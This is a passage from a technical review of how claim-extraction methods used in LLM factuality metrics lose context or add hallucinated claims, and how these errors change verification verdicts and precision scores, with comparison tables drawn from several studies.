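| 1. No context to add | 16.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| 2. Both versions pass, and the short claim's evidence supports both | 47.6 / 47.7 | 48.2 / 48.3 | 51.2 / 51.7 | 50.0 / 51.3 |
| 3. Both pass, but the short claim's evidence does not support the full version | 7.9 / 7.0 | 8.6 / 7.9 | 9.2 / 8.4 | 9.8 / 8.1 |
| 4. The full version fails on its own evidence, but the short claim's evidence supports both | 5.8 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 5.9 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 6.5 |
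| 5. The short claim passes, and neither search supports the full version | 6.5 / 7.5 | 7.1 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 7.4 / 8.2 |
| 6. The short claim fails, and the full version passes | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.9 / 5.6 | 5.5 / 5.6 | 4.5 / 4.4 |
| 7. Both fail | 10.8 / 10.4 | 11.2 / 11.4 | 10.7 / 10.3 | 9.8 / 8.4 |
| **Desirable (1, 2, 4 and 7)** | 80.6 / 80.5 | 78.4 / 78.6 | 78.2 / 78.7 | 78.3 / 79.3 |
| **Misaligned verdicts (5 and 6)** | 11.5 / 12.5 | 13.0 / 13.5 | 12.5 / 13.0 | 11.9 / 12.6 |

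Metropolitansky and Larson count the fourth result as desirable because searching with the short claim worked better than searching with the full one and found evidence that supports both. They count the third as a problem when the reason for a verdict matters. For example, a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies might be shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect called John Miller would support that claim. The verdict would be right and the score unaffected, but the evidence would be about the wrong man.

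Between 84% and 90% of claims lacked some context, depending on the extractor, but verdicts were misaligned for only about one in seven of these. An audit that flagged every claim with a missing detail would therefore greatly overstate how often missing context distorts the verdict.

The errors also partly cancel. If the full version's verdict is correct, and the full version counts as supported when either search supports it, then the short claims overstate precision by the share wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. For Claimify with Google, the overstatement is 6.5 − 5.0 = 1.5 points. Across the four extractors and two search engines, it ranges from 1.2 to 3.8 points. So although more than a tenth of the verdicts were misaligned, the average score would change little. All of the misaligned verdicts would still affect someone who wanted to know which particular claims were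 false.

Even the small net figure may be partly an artefact. The verifier was told to reject a statement if any part of it lacked support in the evidence, and the full versions have more parts. If a page confirms Smith's views on electric vehicles but doesn't mention the podcast episode, the full version fails over a detail that hardly matters. The test would then count the short version as wrongly passed. The language model also added information from outside the answer in 3 of the 80 full versions that Metropolitansky and Larson checked by hand.

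Some of the misalignment may also be search noise, since two searches for the same claim can return different pages, which can change the verdict. The test doesn't measure this noise because it never runs an identical claim twice. The results for Google and Bing are close, but both would include it.

The test leaves out some of the claims that missing context harms most. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded any claim that, according to their entailment check, did not follow from the answer. This removed about 11% of DnD's claims and between 1% and 4% of the other extractors' claims. "If A, then B" does not entail B, so this step could have excluded claims that had lost their "if". The figures therefore mostly cover claims that became vaguer when they lost context, rather than claims that came to assert too much.

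The differences between extractors are too small to matter much when choosing one. Claimify had the highest share of desirable results, but its lead was at most 2.4 points, and with Bing its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. The extractors also drew claims from different sets of sentences, and the sample had 7,158 claims for VeriScore and 16,263 for DnD.

### What happened when people completed the claims

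In a study by Liu and colleagues, annotators reviewed 1,168 claims and added the missing context to those judged to be dependent on it. VeriFact's verifier used evidence from Google to label each claim, before and after revision, as supported, contradicted or undecided. The label changed for 24.9% of the revised claims. Among these, the number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose.

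The rise in contradicted claims suggests that some of the short claims had masked real errors in the answers, as in the Dick Hanley biography. If the added words had only made the claims harder to confirm, one would expect the claims to move mainly from supported to undecided. Liu and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependent claims can make models look more factual than they are.

The 24.9% is about twice the share of misaligned verdicts in Metropolitansky and Larson's test, but the two figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted only claims that a person had thought worth revising, whereas the other test included claims that were missing only trivial details or nothing at all. Liu and colleagues also used three labels, so they counted a change from undecided to contradicted even though it would not affect factual precision. As in the other test, some labels might have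 changed on a second search without any revision, and the experiment had no control group of unrevised claims to show how many.

This result gives a rough limit on how far dependent claims can move precision. If a share m of all claims is dependent and completing them changes the label for 24.9% of those, precision can shift by at most 0.249 × m. It would shift that far only if every change went the same way, for example from supported to one of the other two labels. The limit is about 3 points for the 12.7% of claims that were dependent in Liu and colleagues' first annotation study, and about 14 points for the 56.7% that GPT-4o flagged in their later comparison.

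These estimates combine separate measurements, and the actual shift is probably smaller. The paper doesn't report the net change in the overall score. The 24.9% also comes from answers Liu and colleagues chose because the claims SAFE extracted from them were especially defective. If missing context changes verdicts less often in ordinary answers, even the 3-point figure is too high. The 14-point figure has the further problem that GPT-4o probably flagged many sound claims as dependent, and completing a sound claim should rarely change its label.

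## How can missing context be restored, and what new errors does that bring?

VeriFact's annotators completed dependent claims by hand. A metric that runs over thousands of answers needs a language model to do this, and SAFE, Molecular Facts, Claimify and TriQua each use one in a different way. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) proposed a fifth method in *DNDSCORE* and measured how much the score depends on whether context is added before or after splitting.

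### One claim through five methods

The bridge answer ended with "It closes to lorries when the river floods". Suppose an extractor shortens this to "It closes to lorries", which lacks both the name of the bridge and the flood condition. The table shows what the verifier should receive under each method. These outputs are illustrations based on the methods' instructions, not recorded runs.

| Method | What the verifier receives |
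|---|---|
| SAFE | The Orsel Bridge closes to lorries |
| Molecular Facts | The Orsel Bridge over the River Velle closes to lorries |
| DnDScore | Claim: It closes to lorries. Context: The Orsel Bridge, a steel arch bridge over the River Velle, closes to lorries when the river floods |
| Claimify | The Orsel Bridge closes to lorries when the River Velle floods |
| TriQua | (The Orsel Bridge, closes to, lorries), with the qualifier "condition: when the River Velle floods" |

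SAFE changes claims the least. After splitting the answer into claims, it uses a separate call to give the model each claim along with the whole answer, and the model replaces vague references such as pronouns. This step restores missing names, but it doesn't restore a condition that was lost in the split. A claim without its condition is arguably more dangerous after this revision, because it now looks complete.

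Molecular Facts is designed for names that several people or things share. Gunjal and Durrett want a rewritten claim to have only one possible meaning and to add as little as possible. Among the rewrites that are specific enough, they define the best as

m* = the rewrite m for which |E(m)| is largest,

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player", because more pages about him will confirm the shorter description.

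Nobody can count all those documents, so the method approximates the rule with two calls to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model identifies the claim's subject, recalls others with the same name and picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as occupation or location. In the second, it finds that detail in the answer and adds it to the claim. For example, "Charles Osgood, the commentator" rules out the psychologist Charles E. Osgood. The method assumes that only one entity in a claim is ambiguous, so it does not cover lost conditions.

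DnDScore keeps both the short claim and an expanded version. A single prompt, called DnD, has the model split a sentence into short claims, explain what is ambiguous and write an expanded version of each claim. The verifier receives a reference document and the expanded claim but judges only the short one. The instructions are to add whatever identifies the entities and events, so the flood condition may or may not be restored. Expansion can also change the claim's meaning. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the claim that Michael Collins was a test pilot becomes a statement that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11.

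Claimify should never produce "It closes to lorries", because it resolves ambiguity in the whole sentence before splitting it. A model looks for words with unclear referents and for grammar that allows two readings. Metropolitansky and Larson count an ambiguity as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the preceding sentences. If the model can resolve every ambiguity, it rewrites the sentence. Otherwise, Claimify drops the entire sentence.

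When Claimify splits the sentence, it can also add implied context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words that the extractor inferred, which are therefore less reliable than the rest. None of the paper's evaluations isolates the effect of the brackets on verdicts.

Dropping a sentence can also remove true claims. The bridge answer says that Ines Falk, who also designed the Orsel Opera House, drew up the plans, "and it opened in 1932". Most readers would take "it" to mean the bridge, but it could also mean the opera house. If Claimify dropped the sentence, the list would lose two true claims about Falk along with the false opening date. Precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.86 (6/7), but F1@10 would fall from 0.80 to 0.71.

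Some of the sentences Claimify dropped in Metropolitansky and Larson's study also had usable content. One credited Niels Bohr, Erwin Schrödinger and others with developing quantum mechanics and electron shell theory. Claimify dropped it because it was unclear whether each scientist had worked on both, although the group developed both theories on either reading. Such losses were probably rare, since the reported sample sizes suggest that this step removed only about 1% of otherwise usable sentences. The paper's coverage scores exclude these sentences, so they don't count the lost content as missing.

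TriQua stores the core of a statement as a subject–relation–object triple and attaches *qualifiers* for details such as time, place, cause, source or condition. A qualifier may modify the triple but not another qualifier. The verifier receives the triple and its qualifiers together and lists the parts that fail. In the bridge example, it could reject the flood condition without rejecting the statement that the bridge closes to lorries.

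### Why the order matters

Wanner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino, which says that he "was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". Splitting this sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. A verifier who knows that "he" is Tarantino would judge two of them true.

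Adding context after a sentence is split into claims can spread an error from one claim to the others. For example, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false because of the date. The expanded versions of the other two claims are also false, so the sentence scores 0 out of 3 instead of 2 out of 3.

Adding context before the split causes a different problem. The added context gives Tarantino's full name and describes him as an American filmmaker. Splitting the sentence then produces an extra true claim, that he is an American filmmaker, and the score becomes 3 out of 4. That claim duplicates one from an earlier sentence. The split also removes the description from the other claims, which would again be ambiguous if there were another Quentin Tarantino.

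To see how much this matters in practice, Wanner and colleagues scored biographies by 12 language models against Wikipedia, along with answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The table shows the percentage of claims that the same verifier accepted.

| Order of steps | What the verifier judged | Biographies | Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | Short claim alone | 33.0 | 68.9 |
| Split only | Short claim, with the original sentence as context | 41.5 | 79.2 |
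| Split, then add context | Expanded claim alone | 46.0 | 74.9 |
| Split, then add context | Short claim, with the expanded claim as context | 46.4 | 87.7 |
| Add context, then split | Resulting claim alone | 44.6 | 71.5 |
| Add context, then split | Resulting claim, with the expanded sentence as context | 61.5 | 80.2 |
| Both in one prompt | Short claim alone | 35.9 | 70.4 |
| Both in one prompt | Expanded claim alone | 47.7 | 77.9 |
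| Both in one prompt | Short claim, with the expanded claim as context | 51.6 | 90.8 |

The score for the same biographies ranges from 33.0 to 61.5. The gaps between models change too. When the verifier received only short claims from the split-only method, GPT-4 led Alpaca 65B by 7.1 points. When it received claims and context from sentences expanded before the split, the lead was 0.4 points, and ChatGPT fell from second place to fourth.

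These scores don't show which method is most accurate, because the comparison had no human labels for the biographies. The verifier was also a Llama model with only 7 billion parameters. It rejected the claim "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it when Susan Sarandon's name replaced "She", although the prompt already named the subject of the biography. Almost half of the claims it accepted only after expansion had a pronoun replaced. A stronger verifier might need less context added to the claims.

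The scores with context may also be high because the verifier trusts the context, which comes from the answer under evaluation. DnDScore's prompt instructs the verifier to answer "based on the given reference document and context". If the context states that Tarantino was an influential director in the 1930s, a verifier that trusts it will accept that he worked in 1930s cinema. Consistent with this, adding the context to DnD's short claims turned 16.5% of all verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false, compared with 3.3% from true to false when the verifier judged the expanded claims alone. But trust in the context can't fully explain the high scores, because the original sentence also contains the claim, and supplying that sentence raised the biography score only to 41.5.

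A small human check gives better evidence that context helps. Wanner and colleagues took 100 cases from the Reddit answers in which the short and expanded claims had received opposite verdicts. The verdict on the short claim matched the human label in 16% of cases, compared with 77% for the expanded claim. DnDScore, which shows the verifier both versions, matched in 76%, so it did no better than the expanded claim alone. Because the sample included only disagreements, we can't use it to estimate how often context leads to a wrong verdict when the short and expanded claims receive the same verdict.

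### When the added context is wrong

DnDScore's main advantage should appear when the added context is false. One true extracted claim was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The expanded version gave his real name as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which is a different wrestler's name. The verifier rejected the expanded claim on its own, but accepted the short claim with the expanded one as context. Wanner and colleagues found this pattern in about 3% of cases.

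A false description does more damage when the extractor repeats it. The bridge answer gives the length as 310 metres, while the evidence gives 290. If the extractor wrote "the 310-metre Orsel Bridge" in every claim about the bridge, a strict verifier would reject all of them. Only the claim about the opera house would be accepted, and precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.10 because of one error that a separate claim already contained.

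In that example, the false detail comes from the answer, but an extractor can also add details from memory. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's cases, an answer mentioned the Curiosity rover and the extracted claim called it "NASA's Curiosity rover". The addition is true and probably harmless, but the answer never mentioned NASA. When the researchers checked 80 claims against their sources, outside knowledge and invalid inferences were the most common reasons a claim did not follow from the answer.

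They also criticize Molecular Facts for relying on the model's memory instead of the text. This is only partly fair, because the model uses its memory to decide whether a name is ambiguous and what type of detail would help, but is instructed to take the detail itself from the answer. Gaps in its memory can still cause errors. For example, a model with no information about a second Ann Jansson will not treat the name as ambiguous, so it will not specify which one the answer means.

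Even context taken from the answer can mislead when the answer merges two people. Gunjal and Durrett looked at the point where a biography switches from facts about one person to facts about a namesake. Accuracy fell sharply there for every method. SAFE's prompt and a simpler rewriting prompt did worse than leaving the claims unchanged, while Molecular Facts did 3.5 points better than SAFE's prompt. Rewriting with correct descriptions of the people from Wikipedia did much better than any of them, which suggests that the main difficulty is working out whom the claim is about. These tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer models may do better.

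### Finding the part that failed

Added context can make an error harder to locate, even when it is correct. To verify "The album was released in 2018", a verifier only has to check the year. For "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", it also has to check that the album is a compilation. If it rejects the longer claim, the verdict doesn't show whether the year is wrong.

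Gunjal and Durrett estimated how many of 812 claims from ChatGPT answers have this weakness. They split the answers into short claims, added context, and kept the expanded claims that entailed at least two of the short ones. For each, they chose one added fact and had a language model write an article that supported the answer's other facts but not that one. A verifier then checked the short claim and its expanded version against the article. If it accepted the short claim but rejected the expanded one, the added fact had caused a correct claim to be rejected.

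This happened for 3.9% of the dataset with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simpler prompt. But many of these additions were necessary, such as "in the US" in the claim about the tax deadline. After Gunjal and Durrett removed such cases by hand, 1.7% remained for SAFE's prompt and 9.6% for the simpler one. The often-quoted figure of 6% is the average of these two rates. They didn't include Molecular Facts in this experiment, so the figure doesn't apply to it.

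A 6% vulnerability rate also doesn't mean that 6% of claims receive a wrong verdict. The articles were written to leave out the added fact that would cause an error. In ordinary use, a vulnerable claim contains a hidden error only if the added fact is false or missing from the evidence. If that were true of one in ten added facts, a 6% vulnerability rate would produce errors in about 0.6% of claims.

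Gunjal and Durrett tested Molecular Facts on the 726 claims about people with shared names. The table's results come from this test, except for the last column, which comes from a manual check of 25 claims. As before, a judgement of a supported claim counts as accurate only if it rests on the right person's page.

| Method | Average words | Accurate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Clear with no excess detail |
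|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 7.6 | 68.7% | 12.4% | 1.8% | Not checked |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 10.6% | 3.9% | 4 of 25 |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 10.9% | 2.8% | 6 of 25 |
| Molecular Facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 9.8% | 4.8% | 13 of 25 |

In the manual check of 25 claims, Molecular Facts struck the best balance between resolving ambiguity and not adding too much context, though the sample is too small to measure its lead precisely. SAFE's prompt never added too much, but it left 19 claims ambiguous. The simple prompt was the most accurate overall, but it added too much to 14 claims.

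Adding context barely changed how often the verifier wrongly accepted or rejected claims. The rate was 14.2% without added context, 14.6% with Molecular Facts, and 13.7% and 14.5% with the other two prompts. The gain in accuracy therefore came almost entirely from matching supported claims to the right person's page.

Molecular Facts still brings the score closer to the true precision, cutting the overstatement from 10.6 points to 5.0 (9.8 points of wrongful acceptances minus 4.8 points of wrongful rejections). But more than half of that improvement comes from new wrongful rejections, which offset some of the wrongful acceptances.

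### Does partial credit settle the conflict?

TriQua promises both enough context and a way to see which part failed. Liu and colleagues, the TriQua team, count each triple as one unit and each qualifier as another. After removing repeated units, they calculate

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units.

The sentence about France's population has three units: the figure, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, whereas a method that treats it as a single claim would give it 0.

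This works well when the triple would still be true without its qualifier. An answer that gives the right prize but the wrong year is still correct that the person won the prize. The method can fail when the qualifier is a condition. Suppose the gold-price example becomes a triple about a 20–50% fall, with the loss of jewellery demand as its qualifier. If the evidence supports a forecast of such a fall for another reason, the verifier may reject only the condition. The scoring step then recreates the dependent claim by giving the answer half credit for an unconditional forecast it never made.

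Partial credit can also reward details attached to a false statement. If France's population figure is wrong but the verifier doesn't flag the year or the exclusion, the sentence again gets 2/3. In general, a false triple with m accepted qualifiers gets m/(m + 1), so each additional accepted qualifier raises the score. The verifier is told to list every component that fails, but not that a qualifier fails whenever its triple does.

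In the main test, Liu and colleagues ran TriQuaScore with each of five language models and compared its scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. The average error was 7.9 to 8.5 points. When they scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, the error rose to 9.2 to 10.1 points, partly because this version also didn't remove repeated units. VeriScore's error was 8.7 to 9.0 points, lower than the single-claim version's with every model. TriQua's advantage over VeriScore in this test therefore comes from how it counts units, not from the triples and qualifiers alone.

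The human scores are the share of small, separate facts that annotators found to be supported, so a metric that also counts small units should come closer to them even if its individual verdicts are no better. The rankings also don't clearly show a benefit from qualifiers. RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, matched the human ordering of the biographies slightly better than TriQua with three of the five models.

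Liu and colleagues also had two language models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, judge whether each extracted claim followed from the source text and whether it was self-contained. Almost all claims from the biographies passed, so the table shows results for the harder case, 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact questions. Each pair of percentages lists Qwen3.5's result first.

| Method | Follows from the source | Self-contained |
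|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 92.9 / 90.6 | 91.3 / 92.4 |
| VeriScore | 97.0 / 95.7 | 98.0 / 96.8 |
| TriQua | 98.5 / 98.1 | 95.4 / 94.2 |

TriQua improves on plain triples in both clarity and faithfulness, but compared with VeriScore it mostly trades clarity for faithfulness. The two failure rates sum to 6.1% for TriQua and 5.0% for VeriScore with Qwen3.5 as judge, and to 7.8% and 7.5% with GLM-5. Liu and colleagues' reading of the claims suggests that this is because VeriScore sometimes adds context that the source does not support, which makes a claim clearer but less faithful.

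These checks may miss claims that have lost a necessary qualifier. The instructions for judging whether a claim follows from the source allow the claim to omit a date or place, as long as the main statement stays the same. The self-containment check looks for words that refer to something outside the claim, such as "he" or "the study". A population figure without its year could therefore pass both checks.

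About 40% of the facts had at least one qualifier, and the judges found misuse in only 1% to 2% of those, though they often disagreed about which ones (kappa of about 0.4). In longer answers, a common error was a qualifier that described another qualifier. For instance, if Apple announced a product according to a press release published on Monday, "Monday" is the date of the press release and not necessarily of the announcement.

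Liu and colleagues also tested TriQua on short claims that came with evidence, where the task was to accept or reject each claim as a whole. A single failed component was enough to reject a claim, so there was no partial credit. Checking claims without splitting them scored 0.3 to 4.1 points higher on an F1 measure with all five models. TriQua lost points mainly by rejecting claims labelled as supported.

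The researchers examined 50 of those rejections by hand. In 20 cases, TriQua had rejected a claim that the evidence reasonably supported, and in 4 it had split the claim badly. But in 23 cases, the original claim contained a flaw, such as an exaggeration or an unsupported detail, that both the label and the direct check had missed.

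## What happens when the extractor states something the answer did not say?

The bridge answer gives the opening year as 1932 instead of 1934. If the extractor copies that mistake into a claim and the verifier rejects it, the metric is working as intended. But if the extractor hallucinates a claim that the answer never made, the verdict on that claim is not evidence about the model under evaluation.

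### Four routes to a hallucinated claim

The table shows how each kind of error could change the bridge answer's precision of 0.80, or 8 supported claims out of 10.

| Route | What the extractor writes | Effect on the list | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | Ines Falk grew up in Orsel | Adds a claim | 0.82 if the evidence supports it, 0.73 if not |
| Invalid inference | Buses replaced the trams in 1961 | Adds a claim | 0.82 if the evidence supports it, 0.73 if not |
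| Wrong reference | The Orsel Opera House opened in 1932 | Replaces the false claim about the bridge | 0.90 if the evidence supports it, 0.80 if not |
| Silent correction | The Orsel Bridge opened in 1934 | Replaces the false claim about the bridge | 0.90 |

A wrong reference can also lower the score, if it replaces a true claim with an unsupported one.

Metropolitansky and Larson found real cases of the first three in claims from Copilot answers. In one, an extractor used outside knowledge to add "NASA" before "Curiosity rover". Their example of an invalid inference comes from an answer about the Eiffel Tower, the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair. The answer said some critics thought the tower did not suit the city's architecture, but the extracted claim placed those critics at the fair.

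Their example of a wrong reference comes from an answer about promising medical technologies. Its entry on digital health said that "these technologies", meaning tools such as telemedicine and health apps, could make healthcare more affordable. The extractor applied the statement to eight fields, including brain mapping and immunotherapy. If the evidence doesn't show that brain mapping will make care cheaper, the answer loses credit because of a prediction it didn't contain.

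Silent correction can only raise the score, because it replaces a false statement with a true one. The extractor can make a correction only if it learned the fact in training or the fact appears elsewhere in the answer. Silent correction is therefore most likely with well-known facts, and when the extractor is a stronger model than the one being evaluated.

An extractor that corrects false claims would favour weaker models, which make more of the mistakes that a strong extractor could recognise. Suppose one model has a precision of 0.90 and another 0.60, and the extractor corrects a quarter of each model's false claims. The scores become 0.925 and 0.70, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. These figures are illustrative, since none of the studies below measures how often extractors correct errors.

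### Separating the extractor's errors from the model's

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* points out that a metric such as FActScore attributes its result entirely to the model that wrote the text, although errors can also arise when the metric splits that text into claims. The extractor can add claims the text never made or omit claims it did make, including false ones. The more reliable the extraction, the more of the score we can attribute to the model.

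The paper therefore proposes a separate measure of extraction quality, DecompScore. It uses the same procedure as FActScore, but the verifier receives the sentence that the extractor split instead of passages from Wikipedia. Suppose there are n passages, and cᵢ is the number of claims from passage i that their source sentences support. Then

DecompScore = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

DecompScore is the average number of claims per passage, so it has no fixed maximum. The paper recommends the method with the highest DecompScore, reasoning that more complete and finer splitting produces more supported claims. The table gives results for five methods on biographies written by 12 language models.

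| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% |
| PredPatt, which splits sentences by their grammar | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% |

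DecompScore rewards extractors for producing more supported claims, so it can rank a less faithful method above a more faithful one. PredPatt, which turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", produced about four unsupported claims per biography, compared with 0.2 for WiCE's prompt. Its DecompScore is still much higher because it also produced more supported claims. An extractor could also raise its DecompScore by repeating supported claims.

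The last column is a better guide to hallucinated claims. Metropolitansky and Larson compare their own results with these percentages rather than with DecompScore.

To check the verifier's judgements, the paper also counted supported claims with a trained entailment model, and the two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.998. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts mostly reflect how many claims there were. With FActScore's prompt, GPT-4's biographies produced about 58 claims each and Alpaca 7B's about 17. The verifier and the entailment model could disagree about which claims lacked support and still produce almost the same totals.

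### How many claims fail to follow from the answer?

Metropolitansky and Larson also measured entailment for the four extraction methods whose verdicts they compared. A claim passed if it had to be true whenever the source sentence, its context and the user's question were true. GPT-4o, which had extracted the claims, also judged them.

The last two columns of the table show how far a model's precision would move if the evidence supported every claim that failed the test, or none of them. Both columns use the shift formula from the first section, with a precision of 0.80 for the model's sound claims.

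| Method | Claims tested | Entailed | Not entailed | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 10.9% | 2.2 points | 8.7 points |

All the differences between methods were statistically significant except the one between Claimify and VeriScore. Hallucinated claims could hardly affect the average score for those two methods, which fits the low rates of such claims in recent human audits, but they could affect it greatly for DnD.

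These limits assume that hallucinated claims are added to the list. If every failed claim instead replaced a sound one that had the opposite verdict, precision could change by the full share in the "not entailed" column, which is 10.9 points for DnD. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because some invented claims are true and errors in opposite directions cancel.

The paper doesn't explain DnD's high failure rate. Part of the reason may be that DnD has no instructions for sentences without factual content. It extracted claims from 96.5% of all sentences, compared with 58.3% for Claimify, and turning advice or opinion into a factual claim might often require inventing something. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE extracted claims from 98.7% of sentences and its failure rate was less than a third of DnD's. DnD's single prompt may also make it easier for the model to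 add things.

### Can another model detect them?

To test the judge, Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand, 20 from each method, without looking at the judge's verdicts. They also tested a trained entailment model, a much smaller system that classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

| Judge | Text it received | Disagreements with the human labels |
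|---|---|---|
| Trained entailment model | Source sentence only | 32 of 80 |
| Trained entailment model | Question, context and source sentence | 12 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | Question, context and source sentence | 5 of 80 |

When the entailment model was given only the source sentence, it rejected many good claims because the extractor had resolved a reference. For example, one sentence said that "it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim correctly named the programming language Plankalkül. The name was in the previous sentence, which the model did not receive. Filtering claims this way would penalize the rewriting that decontextualization requires.

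Adding the question and context helped, but the input often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so some of the context had to be cut. The model also struggled with claims that combined information from several places.

GPT-4o wrongly rejected two claims that followed from the answer. In the published example, the claim combined several sentences about flamenco's history, and GPT-4o looked for all the details in one sentence. It also accepted three claims that did not follow from the answer, those about NASA, the World's Fair and the medical technologies.

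These three misses are nearly 4% of the sample, several times the failure rates the judge found for Claimify and VeriScore. The sample has only 20 claims per method, too few to show whether those two methods produced any of the misses. Their lead over DnD is convincing, but their true entailment rates could be a few points below 99%.

Using GPT-4o as both extractor and judge may hide some errors. A model that adds "NASA" because it learned in training who built the Curiosity rover may accept the addition for the same reason. A judge from another company would help only if it had not learned this fact, and most large models have. It might be better to make the judge quote the words in the answer that support each part of the claim.

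People can also disagree about whether a sentence entails a claim. In a related check, Metropolitansky and Larson considered a sentence that mentioned Einstein's "recognition" that light always travels at a constant speed. They marked the claim that light does so as unsupported because they read the sentence as a report of Einstein's view, but many readers would take "recognition" to imply that the view is correct.

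### Discarding, filtering and forbidding

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding every claim that the original text does not support. This works well for an added claim, such as the one about Falk's childhood, because removing it leaves the list as it should have been.

An entailment check works less well when the hallucinated claim has replaced another. If the extractor corrects the bridge's opening year to 1934, the check should reject the new claim, since the answer says 1932. Discarding the new claim leaves 8 supported claims out of 9, or 0.89. The correct score is 0.80, and keeping it would have given 0.90. Discarding it barely corrects the score because the answer's false claim about 1932 is still missing from the list. Restoring that claim would require a second extraction or a check for missing claims.

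Another approach is to train the extractor on claims that have already passed an entailment check. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write claims and a search query for each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated the training examples and checked whether all the claims from an answer followed from the question and answer, whether they covered all the checkable content, and whether each made sense on its own. Separate checks covered the queries.

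More than 90% of the examples passed the entailment check, but only 61.8% passed the check for making sense on their own. In one published failure, the answer said that Judas led the guards to the Garden of Gethsemane, but the extracted claim was about the Latvian name for a convent yard. This error is easy to catch, so the example doesn't show whether the filter would also catch a subtle addition like "NASA".

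The benefit of filtering the claims is also unclear. Xu and colleagues tested versions of their system on sentences that human annotators had labelled as hallucinated or not. The table covers the sentences each version could verify.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 for hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 77.4% | 72.3 |
| Claims filtered | 77.1% | 71.2 |
| Queries filtered | 78.3% | 72.9 |
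| Both filtered | 78.9% | 74.2 |

Filtering only the claims did slightly worse overall than no filtering. It raised accuracy in English from 78.2% to 79.4% but lowered it in Chinese from 76.5% to 74.2%. Filtering the claims helped when the queries were filtered too, though differences this small could be due to chance. The claim filter combined three criteria, so even a clear gain would not have shown that entailment was responsible.

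A prompt can also forbid the extractor to correct anything. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) do this in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. Their system, HallDetect, checks whether a text is faithful to a source document. They instruct the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory", and not to use outside knowledge, rephrase or interpret, so that the system checks what the text says rather than a silently corrected version.

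The rule against changing the answer's words conflicts with decontextualization. The same prompt asks for standalone sentences, but the extractor can't make "It opened in 1932" standalone without replacing "It". Oukelmoun and colleagues name lost pronoun references as the pipeline's main bottleneck because they lead to false contradictions.

Such errors are harmful in HallDetect, which flags a whole text if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. On news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, but between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Lost references may explain some of these false alarms, but the strict rule would produce some even without them. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare their prompt with an ordinary one, so its effect on silent correction is unknown.

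A less strict prompt would allow the extractor to replace pronouns and restore names from the answer, but not to change dates, numbers or relationships. That would permit the edits that decontextualization needs and forbid the most harmful corrections. However, evidence from peer reviews suggests that the extractor might not follow the instruction.

In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite reviewers' comments as short premises, which another model then checked against the paper under review. They instructed GPT-5.5 not to add facts that the reviewer had neither stated nor implied. They then examined a sample of false alarms, meaning correct comments that received some of the lowest scores. For reviews of language-processing papers, they traced 58% of these to the rewriting step, where a premise added to the comment, changed its target or made it vaguer.

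The 58% is measured on a sample of failures rather than all comments, and it includes premises that lost precision as well as those that gained content, so it is not a rate of hallucinated claims. The prompt also encourages invention by asking for implicit premises. A reviewer who asks "Did the authors test other models?" may be implying that they did not, or may simply want to know.

### The effect on final scores

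None of these studies fully isolates the effect of hallucinated claims on a final score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* comes close by calculating FActScore before and after discarding claims that their source sentence did not support. With FActScore's own prompt, the average score across the 12 models rose from 35.3 to 38.0. Across all models and extraction methods, the score rose in 80 of 84 cases, which suggests that Wikipedia usually didn't support the discarded claims either.

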